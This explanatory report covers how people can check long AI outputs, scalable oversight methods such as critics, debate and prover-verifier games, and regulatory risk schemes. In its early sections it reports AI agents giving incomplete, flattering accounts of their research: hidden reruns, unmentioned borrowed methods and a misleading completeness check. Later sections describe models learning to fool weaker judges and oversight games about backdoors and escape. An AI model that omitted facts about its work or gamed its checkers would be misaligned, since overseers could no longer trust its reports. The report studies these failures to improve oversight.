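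Agents also leave out unflattering facts about their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

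Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, or that they drew heavily on existing work. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so checking them sentence by sentence wouldn't have been enough. The researchers discovered the problem because they had the transcripts and knew the field. They concluded that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully.

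Newer models still make such omissions. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper during training, got the highest score on Epoch AI's task by adapting part of the paper's method, called SDPO. According to Owen and Bye, its report didn't mention SDPO or any reliance on existing work, though the model had searched for "SDPO" in its starting code. A user who read only the report could have thought the method was new.

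Disclosing everything can also make a paper harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents submit their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviewers mixed the serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the other paper, found it so "dense and heavily hedged" that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done. By then, the researchers had already asked the agents to rewrite their papers more accessibly.

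### How an early error spreads

In long tasks, later steps rely on earlier ones. One agent in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, running Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included only one setting for those families. The agent then wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, even though four planned experiments had never started, and the agent still relied on the checker in its later reviews.

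Lee and colleagues found the same general weakness, accepting a limited check as proof that the whole task was done, in 58 of the 64 agent runs they inspected. A report of "all 41 runs completed" is accurate in a sense, and a user who asked for the checker's output would find that it matched the report.

Errors can also pass between agents. In systems like the one that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, a planning agent writes a plan, several research agents write one-page notes, and a writing agent turns the plan and notes into a report. It may paraphrase either, and the plan usually has no citations. If a research note gives a dose as 50 mg when the trial used 5 mg, the writing agent has no indication that the figure is wrong.

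Suppose ten claims in the 200-claim report are wrong. If the reader could detect each error separately, checking 30 claims at random would give her an 81% chance of finding at least one. But suppose one of the ten misreports a dose and the other nine are calculated from it. Those nine would agree with each other and with the stated dose, which would make her more confident in the wrong answer. She would find the error only by checking the dose against its source, and there is a 15% chance that the dose is among the 30 claims she picks.

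### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of experts' time to judge 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim. At that rate, checking a 200-claim report would take 83 hours. An ordinary report might take much less, because the researchers chose difficult claims and their figure includes later rounds in which experts re-examined disputed ones. But they also note that a single claim can take hours.

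Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on how long the work would take without AI. If the oncologist could write her own review in 40 hours, a check of 6 hours 40 minutes would save her most of a working week. A check of 83 hours would take about twice as long as writing the review herself, so she would probably check only part of it and hope the rest was right. Her own review might also contain mistakes, but she would at least know which papers she had read.

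Research projects are a more extreme case. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading each paper thoroughly takes days and requires experts on the exact question, so they could study only two. They found such experts by choosing questions that people had already answered. Someone who asks an agent a new question has no original author to check the answer.

### Are models improving fast enough?

One objection is that models make fewer mistakes every few months, and a lot of evidence supports this. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models and judged that 44% had largely ceased to hold. One of these was a 2023 finding that 55% of ChatGPT's citations in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invent citations in response to the same prompts. Studies from 2024, such as those of medical answers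 and legal tools, may well be out of date too.

The long papers that agents write are also improving. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, papers by Claude Opus 5 failed about 40% of the items in the integrity check, and papers by its successor, Opus 5.5, failed about 10%. The failure rate also fell from 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

A model that passes more integrity items doesn't always produce more papers that pass all of them. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the items, but only 11 of its 15 papers had no failures. Opus 5.5 passed slightly more items than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its failures were spread over more papers, so only four of its papers had no failures, compared with six of Sol's.

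The scores need some caution because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, also graded its own papers. Queen and Zou found that AI judges' preference for their own output is one of the few effects that has grown stronger. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a different judge on 30 of the papers, twice as many passed. The ranking of the companies' models stayed the same, but the pass rates depend on the judge.

Citation support has improved less than integrity scores. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, sources supported 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's cited claims but only 54% of those by its successor, Opus 4.6. The share also fell from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. Most of the 2026 models scored in roughly the same range as the search engines that Liu and colleagues audited in 2023, which wrote much shorter answers. The studies used different questions and scoring rules, so the similar scores don't prove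 that citation support has stayed the same. They do suggest that avoiding invented sources and reporting real ones accurately are separate skills.

At the same error rate per claim, longer outputs are also more likely to contain an error. If an output makes $n$ claims, each with an error rate of $p$, the chance of at least one error is roughly $1-e^{-np}$, which depends only on the product $np$.

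| Claims in the report | Time for a full check | Chance of an error at 1% a claim | Chance of an error at 0.1% a claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 66 hours 40 minutes | Almost 100% | 86% |

If a model's error rate falls tenfold but its reports grow ten times as long, each report is about as likely to contain an error as before. If the length stays the same, a fivefold improvement like the ones above would cut the chance of an error in the 200-claim report from 87% to 33%. But people use better models for bigger jobs, and in three years researchers have gone from auditing paragraphs to auditing whole research projects. On the evidence so far, accuracy gains are outweighing the effect of length for the jobs that people gave AI a year or two ago, but haven't yet done so for the longest jobs they give it now.

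Greater accuracy also doesn't make a report faster to check. At an error rate of 0.1%, there is on average one error in every five 200-claim reports, and checking every claim in one report still takes 6 hours 40 minutes. Hardly anyone will spend that long. The reader may be right to trust such a report, but her safety then depends on the model's accuracy, which someone else has to measure.

### Where a rule for single recommendations stops fitting

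The condition in US law that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation makes most sense when she can trace the recommendation to its basis, decide whether the basis supports it, and still have time to act. A drug alert usually allows this, but an answer with a dozen references may take too long to check during an appointment.

Length alone, however, doesn't determine whether a user can check an output. A 20-page printout of drug alerts, one for each of 200 patients and each with a link to the drug's label, would be as long as the oncologist's review. But it would consist of 200 separate recommendations, and a pharmacist could check the alert for the patient in front of her without reading the others. A rule written for single recommendations would therefore fit it well.

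Suppose an AI system reads the same 60 papers as the review and gives the oncologist only two sentences, naming the best treatment and the main reason for it. She can read them in ten seconds, but to check whether they are right, she still needs to know which papers the system relied on, which it passed over and how it weighed them. Whatever the length of the text, the rule stopped describing the product once she no longer had time to reconstruct how the system selected and weighed the evidence behind its recommendation.

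The dividing line therefore depends on the reader's time as well as the output. A hospital committee that spends three months choosing a standard treatment could read all 60 papers, search for missing trials and debate how to weigh the evidence. The review might then be a reviewable recommendation in the ordinary sense. For an oncologist about to see a patient, the same review, with all 60 papers linked, is closer to a second opinion from a colleague she can't question properly.

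## Can AI help users verify what they cannot check alone?

An oncologist with no time to read 60 papers could ask a second AI system to read them and point out errors in the treatment review. Scalable oversight researchers hope that this kind of help can restore people's ability to check. Most of their methods assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and easier still when a likely error has been pointed out. If the second system flags a dose on page 11 as misquoted, the oncologist can compare that page with the trial in a few minutes instead of searching 200 claims for the error.

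Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training a model for human approval can make its errors harder for people to notice, so such training isn't enough to help users verify its answers.

### Models that criticise an answer

In the simplest method, one model writes an answer, another writes a critique of it, and a judge reads both and decides whether the answer is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. AI models filled all the roles, and the judge was always weaker than the others. The critique helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, where judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than when they read only what the answer's author wrote. It made no difference in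 the other two pairings.

The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the two failures, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people could easily make the same mistake of checking less. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of several rounds of argument, which is encouraging for busy users.

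OpenAI had already tried AI critics with human reviewers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. A model then wrote several critiques of the altered code, the programmers ranked them, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that ranked highly. Because the programmers knew where the bug was, they could tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded good.

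The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, but made fewer false reports. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by rejecting false reports, not by finding bugs the model had missed.

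Judging an AI's critique can also be too hard for a user. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One wrote that an AI system had made a good point that the human reviewers had missed. Another, commenting on three separate criticisms, said that he or she was no expert in the procedure but that "this critique seems reasonable". That scientist was accepting the critique on trust, much as a user might accept the original output. This is risky because AI reviewers make mistakes too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on a trial at the AI conference AAAI, found that people valued AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, but also complained of factual errors and misreadings.

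### Two models argue and a person decides

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers, each replies to the other's arguments, and a less informed judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

The largest recent test with human judges gives them some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among five conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued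 for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is real, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judgements made with a reported confidence of at least 85% after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

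An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller gain. Debates about COVID-19 claims improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing from one adviser slightly reduced it.

These comparisons overstate the benefit of debate, because the lone adviser had to defend the wrong answer about half the time, while real assistants usually try to give the right one. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies in which human judges did no better overall with extra assistance than when they just consulted a strong model that could argue for its own answer rather than an assigned one. The researchers knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a modern model. So the human experiments suggest that debate protects people from a misleading adviser, but not that it improves on a good one. A regulator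 might still value that protection, since users can't always tell which kind of adviser they have.

Older experiments help explain when debate works. Carro and colleagues write that short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found gains when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat answering directly. The oncologist falls between these cases because she can open all 60 papers but can't read most of them in ten minutes.

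Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model isn't a safe shortcut. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic and rewarded it for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly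 on the correct answers.

But critics can fool judges too. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge was biased towards. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain a problem. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, critics will probably learn to exploit the judge.

### Answers written for a weaker checker

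Instead of providing a critic, a developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to check. OpenAI tried this with a prover-verifier game, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The training repeats a cycle:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct.
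2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains again, this time with the new deceptive solutions included.

The aim is a verifier that accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones, however cleverly the prover writes them. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the helpful prover was trained, people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. But a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people found increasingly hard to follow.

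OpenAI's clearer model was less accurate, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, against 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, while keeping the same answer. In their tests with small models, this system was right 56.9% of the time, about as often as the original solver, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

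Both projects used problems with known answers, which the training requires. Nobody has a comparable set of answers for the best treatment for each cancer patient, so it's unclear how well the method would work for the oncologist's review.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A person who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed having a person break a hard question into easier ones, get AI help with each, and combine the results. Debate can take much less work, because the judge needs to follow only the part that the debaters disagree about.

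Suppose two AI systems give different totals for 200 invoices. A manager asks each for the total of the first 100 and of the last 100. The systems must disagree about at least one half, so she picks a half they disagree about and splits it again. After at most eight splits, she has a single invoice to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves results of this general kind for mathematical functions. It measures the smallest amount of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and that amount is small even for complex problems.

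Splitting the task works well for the invoices because any error in the total must come from an error in some part. But a mistake in the oncologist's review may lie in how it weighs the papers. Splitting also creates more chances to miss an error. If a task has ten parts and a person has an independent 95% chance of judging each one correctly, she has only about a 60% chance of judging all ten correctly.

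### How far can a weaker overseer reach?

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight holds up as the gap in ability widens. They set AI models against each other in games and gave them Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If an overseer has a rating of $E_G$ in a game and the system it oversees has $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

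An overseer 400 points weaker at the game should therefore win about one time in 11. But a model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so the researchers estimated how skill in each role changed as models became more capable.

They also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps.

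| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberately hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is far higher than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates fell further for stronger systems. The games were simple, the researchers told the models to deceive, and all the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real product. In a hopeful result for debate, models with more general ability were better judges but no harder to judge as debaters.

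### Proofs that a computer can check

For some outputs, length is hardly an obstacle to verification any more. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of prime numbers. Alpöge released no paper, only code for Lean, a program that checks proofs (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code runs to 17 million lines. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At five minutes a page, reading them would take about ten years of full-time work.

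Verifying the proof took about a day. In Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the proof's author is. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that if an AI system writes nonsense, the checker will reject it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. But someone who understood the mathematics had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library.

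Software developers can use the same approach. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. An earlier effort to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

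Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* explains why such work can grow so quickly. People define correctness once for a whole type of task, so the amount of human oversight stays the same however many tasks the AI completes.

The proofs guarantee only the properties they state. Some of those in Anthropic's project show that single-threaded test programs, built from a library for one kind of chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't show that the library computes the right answer. A company might prove that its insulin calculator never recommends more than a programmed maximum dose, but a doctor would still have to decide whether that maximum was safe. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a sentence, but a full description of what hospital software should do could run to hundreds of pages, and proving that the software matched it wouldn't reveal mistakes in the description.

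### Can models tell what a checker can settle?

If a rule favoured automatically checked outputs, someone would have to separate them from the rest. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether AI models can do this. Fixed code can settle whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was "adequate", which takes judgement. Rhodes had four models from three companies classify 832 requirements by whether they called for a fixed check or judgement. The requirements came from six collections, including the EU's AI Act, US financial guidance and the rules for a working AI credit agent.

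The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, scoring between 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the regulatory text, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o assigned to a judge 74% of the requirements that code could settle, while Llama 3.1 assigned to code 37% of those that needed judgement.

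The credit agent's rules were more worrying, because all four models erred in the same direction. GPT-4o, which had been the most cautious model on regulatory text, classified 71% of the requirements that needed judgement as ones fixed code could settle. Rhodes suggests that the rules look more mechanical than they are. One forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A simple check seems possible because the record contains a field for consent, but the agent fills in that field, so the check would only confirm what the agent had written.

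Keeping only the answers that several models all gave worked well when the models made different errors. On the regulatory text, 97% of the requirements that all four models called checkable were. On the agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, the figure was 83%. Rhodes also tried writing a check for each requirement and comparing its results with an AI judge's. In the group of requirements whose checks had matched the judge best on earlier cases, the checks matched it 77% of the time on new ones, compared with 30% in the worst group. But requirements in the best group were not reliably more likely to be checkable, since a check can reproduce a judge's opinion very well even when the question needs judgement.

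Rhodes then required each check to rely only on records that the agent couldn't alter, and to give the same result when someone reworded the record. This removed most of the wrongly admitted requirements, but also many that code could have settled. The evidence is limited because the agent's rules contained only 73 requirements from one product, other AI models supplied most of the reference labels, and the four models are old. But a newer reasoning model did worse, wrongly calling 92% of the judgement requirements in the agent's rules checkable. So a maker shouldn't be able to put its product in a lighter tier just because an AI model has classified the outputs as checkable.

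### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Help from a second model is worth much less if it makes the same errors as the system it checks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap by having AI judges choose the better of two responses and comparing their choices with trusted answers. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges provide about as much information as

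$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The researchers' main group of ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

Suppose an AI system and its checker are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 8% of the system's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, it would miss $0.08+0.56\times0.92$, or about 60%, and catch only about 40%, even though it is right 92% of the time. The correlation for medical advice could be higher or lower, so someone would have to measure it.

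An AI checker from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated even between two different kinds of AI judge. Using a checker from the same company can still make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one.

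A regulator also cannot rely on contradictions between models to reveal errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same error leave no contradiction to detect. For example, two systems that learned the same outdated dose from the same textbooks will agree on it however often someone asks.

This is already a problem in medicine. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies that used AI models to judge AI outputs. In 27, the only judges were OpenAI's GPT models. Thirteen of the 49 involved no human experts, and 36 didn't test the judges for bias. The researchers warn that when a judge shares training data with the system it evaluates, the usual measures of agreement can't distinguish accurate judgement from "shared ignorance".

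Independence should therefore be measured rather than inferred from a company's name. The best evidence would come from giving the checker outputs that experts know are wrong, including real mistakes by the system it will check. The two systems should also share fewer mistakes if the checker reads the original trials instead of the first system's notes, or if ordinary code redoes the calculations. Even weaker models can add information if they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models above, so independence isn't the only thing that matters.

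### Does another model's check count as the user's?

Suppose a company adds an AI checker to the system that wrote the oncologist's review. If the checker shows her a sentence in a trial that contradicts the review, and she reads it, she has verified that point herself with help. If it only displays a green tick, she has verified nothing and is relying on two AI systems instead of one.

A checker's tick may still make the product safer. If the system is wrong 4% of the time and the checker stops 40% of those errors, 2.4% of outputs are still wrong. This lowers the product's error rate but doesn't make the user better able to catch the remaining errors. The company should get credit for the lower rate by testing the system and checker together, just as it would for a better model. Treating the tick as the user's review would let almost any product into a lighter tier, since a company can add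 a checker to anything. Aviation rules are already stricter, requiring a company to qualify a checking tool if it relies on the tool's results in place of a required check.

Even a checker that gives reasons helps mainly with the errors it finds. When it finds no errors, the oncologist has no new passage to read and may feel safe enough to skip her own check. So a trial of assisted checking has to include errors that the checker misses.

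### Will assisted checking keep pace?

Optimists can point out that the progress that makes AI systems harder to check also makes them better critics. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Debate theory suggests that people may need to look at only a small part of a complicated argument to judge it. For some tasks, machine-checked proof has already removed the limit on length.

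Pessimists can reply that a critic is useful only if the person can recognise a good criticism. Elasky and colleagues note earlier evidence that larger models become better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so it isn't clear which effect will be larger. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the most capable judges also had more of their errors in common than weaker ones did.

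AI's ability to help users check a very capable system's work depends largely on whether people can reduce a flaw to something small enough for them to see. They can do this with a wrong invoice or an invalid step in a proof, but perhaps not with a subtle misjudgement about which of 60 trials deserves the most weight, because assessing a critic's objection may take as much expertise as the original review. Optimists about AI-assisted checking are already right about outputs with a precise standard of correctness. For other outputs, individual judges in the best recent debate experiment were right less than 60% of the time, which is far too low to justify relaxing other safeguards.

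If the methods succeed, a rule that exempts checkable outputs will exempt more and more products. Drug alerts, calculations and software with proved properties might no longer be regulated, while treatment reviews and long-range predictions still would be. Users of the remaining products would stop few errors or none, so nearly all the protection would have to come from the systems' own accuracy. These products' outputs most need evaluation by someone other than the maker or the user, and they are also the hardest to evaluate. An outside evaluator will be tempted to use AI judges. To find out which errors the judges share with the system, the evaluator will need cases whose answers people have established independently.

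## How could a rule use verifiability without taking it for granted?

A regulator could test users, as well as AI judges, on cases with independently established answers. It could plant known errors in a tool's outputs and count how many of them users catch, instead of assuming that users who can check will do so. Whether it needs that count depends on how the rule uses verifiability.

### Four designs

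Lawmakers could make verifiability a pass-or-fail condition, as in the US exemption for clinical software. They could make it one of several factors, so that it raises or lowers a product's tier without deciding it alone. They could treat it as a risk control, a safeguard that counts only if the maker proves it works. Or they could ignore it and set tiers by severity and autonomy alone.

| Design | What it rewards | How a maker could game it | What it costs |
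| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate to exemption | Showing sources and methods | Add references that nobody opens | Nobody counts the errors that get through |
| One axis among several | Selling to users who know the subject | Name specialists as the intended users, then sell to everyone | Many close calls for reviewers |
| Risk control the maker must prove | Errors that users actually catch | Test unusually careful people on unusually obvious errors | Trials, repeated after updates |
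| No role | Less autonomy and less dangerous uses | Add an approval step that changes little | No reward for making errors easier to find |

Suppose software ranks treatments, and its users catch 20% of its errors. The maker adds a link to every study, but users catch no more errors. Under a gate, the links could still exempt the product from regulation entirely. Under a grid, they might move it down a step. Under a rule that demands proof, they would earn no credit. If the maker then redesigns the display and users catch 80% of errors, the gate provides no further benefit, because the product has already passed it. Only the rule that demands proof clearly rewards the redesign and not the links.

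Proving that users catch a system's errors is expensive, and a trial that a large company could easily afford could keep a small one from selling a good drug checker. Setting tiers by severity and autonomy alone avoids that cost, and the tiers don't go out of date when users become less careful. But because this approach ignores users' checks, it overstates the number of errors that get through, by a quarter if users stop 20% of errors and by a factor of ten if they stop 90%.

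A regulator could also combine designs by using severity and autonomy to set a device's class, then reducing what the maker has to do within that class if there is proof that users catch errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that "meaningful human oversight" is relevant to risk controls, monitoring and the evidence a maker must provide, but doesn't by itself determine the class.

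### Schemes that use other axes

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published a grid for medical software in 2014. One axis is the significance of the information the software provides. The software can treat or diagnose, drive the next test or treatment, or only inform. Treating and diagnosing lead to immediate or near-term action. The other axis is the state of the patient. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* explains that the grid's category IV has the highest impact on patients or public health and category I the lowest.

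| State of the patient | Software only informs | Software drives the next step | Software treats or diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) lists 16 things that affect patient safety, including the user's ability to detect a wrong output. That ability isn't one of the two main factors that determine the risk category, and the document says that other aspects don't influence it. But its definition of a serious condition assumes that users can detect erroneous recommendations because treatment isn't normally urgent. Its definition of a non-serious condition makes a similar assumption because treatment is usually non-invasive. Users who have time to notice an error may still miss it, and the categorization doesn't require evidence that they notice errors.

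The framework makes one adjustment for users. It treats a serious situation as critical if lay people use the software without a specialist's support. Software that drives treatment in a serious situation therefore rises from category II to III when a patient uses it alone. This resembles the FDA's 2026 idea of moving software for patients up its consequences axis.

Otherwise the grid can put very different products in the same category. A drug-interaction alert arguably drives treatment in a serious situation, while a review of the options for a patient with advanced cancer informs treatment in a critical one. Both combinations are category II, but the alert is far easier to check. According to Robeznieks, in *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*, the American Medical Association made a related complaint to the FDA in 2019, that the grid ignores whether a person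 can intervene.

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) uses different factors to assess the risk of AI that helps companies produce evidence about drugs. The Digital Medicine Society summarizes them as model influence, which is how much the AI contributes relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be. A company first defines the question and the context in which it will use the model, then gathers evidence in proportion to the risk.

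BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes the agency's example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. An AI model sorts trial participants by risk, and those at low risk go home while the others stay in hospital. The model's influence is high because it alone determines where a participant goes. The consequence of an error is high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

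Suppose the trial also gave every participant a blood test that detected the danger, and used both results to decide. The model's influence would fall, though a wrong decision would be just as harmful. The blood test is a better safeguard than asking a doctor to read the model's explanation, because its result can contradict the model's even when nobody doubts the model. But influence depends on how much weight the other evidence gets, not on whether that evidence would expose a mistake. A company could add three weak predictors, all based on the same patient records as the model, and argue that the model was now only one of four sources.

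The guidance was still a draft in February 2026 (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*), and in June the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version. A final version may follow, since the agency's agenda of 85 planned drug guidance documents includes AI (RAPS, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more*).

A third scheme, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), is for organisations that build their own AI agents. The organisation scores an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. Liu and colleagues argue that low scores elsewhere should never make up for one high score, so a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. Their typical decision support system leaves the final decision to a human and averages only 1.42, below the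 1.5 that marks medium risk, but it still goes into the highest tier because some such systems handle regulated data.

Under the rules as stated, the average never changes the result. Any score of 3 means Tier 3, and any score of 2 means at least Tier 2, so only an agent that scores 1 on all 12 dimensions can be in Tier 1.

Neither verifiability nor accuracy is among the 12 dimensions. A drug-interaction checker and the oncologist's reviewing system both use patient records, so both would be in Tier 3. If the framework added verifiability as a thirteenth dimension, a bad score could raise an agent's tier, but a good score could never lower it. This would at least stop a maker from offsetting a dangerous use by adding footnotes.

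Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may seem too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they say has drastically improved efficiency. They reply that flagging risks early lets developers add safeguards and helps products last. That may be true for developers, but a regulator that put most tools in its highest tier would have little time for each. Liu and colleagues also concede that two people may score the same agent differently.

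### Planting errors to see what users catch

None of these schemes measures how well users check. A regulator that wanted to know could require a test along these lines:

1. Collect outputs from the current version and have experts find the mistakes in them. Add invented mistakes of the same kinds, including omissions.
2. Recruit the people who will actually use the product, and give them their normal time, tools and workload.
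3. Mix the wrong outputs with right ones, so that rejecting everything doesn't look like vigilance.
4. Record whether each user checked, whether those who checked recognised the error, and whether the correction would have come in time. These are $c$, $d$ and $a$ in the formula for expected harm.
5. Compare the share of errors that users stopped with a threshold based on severity.

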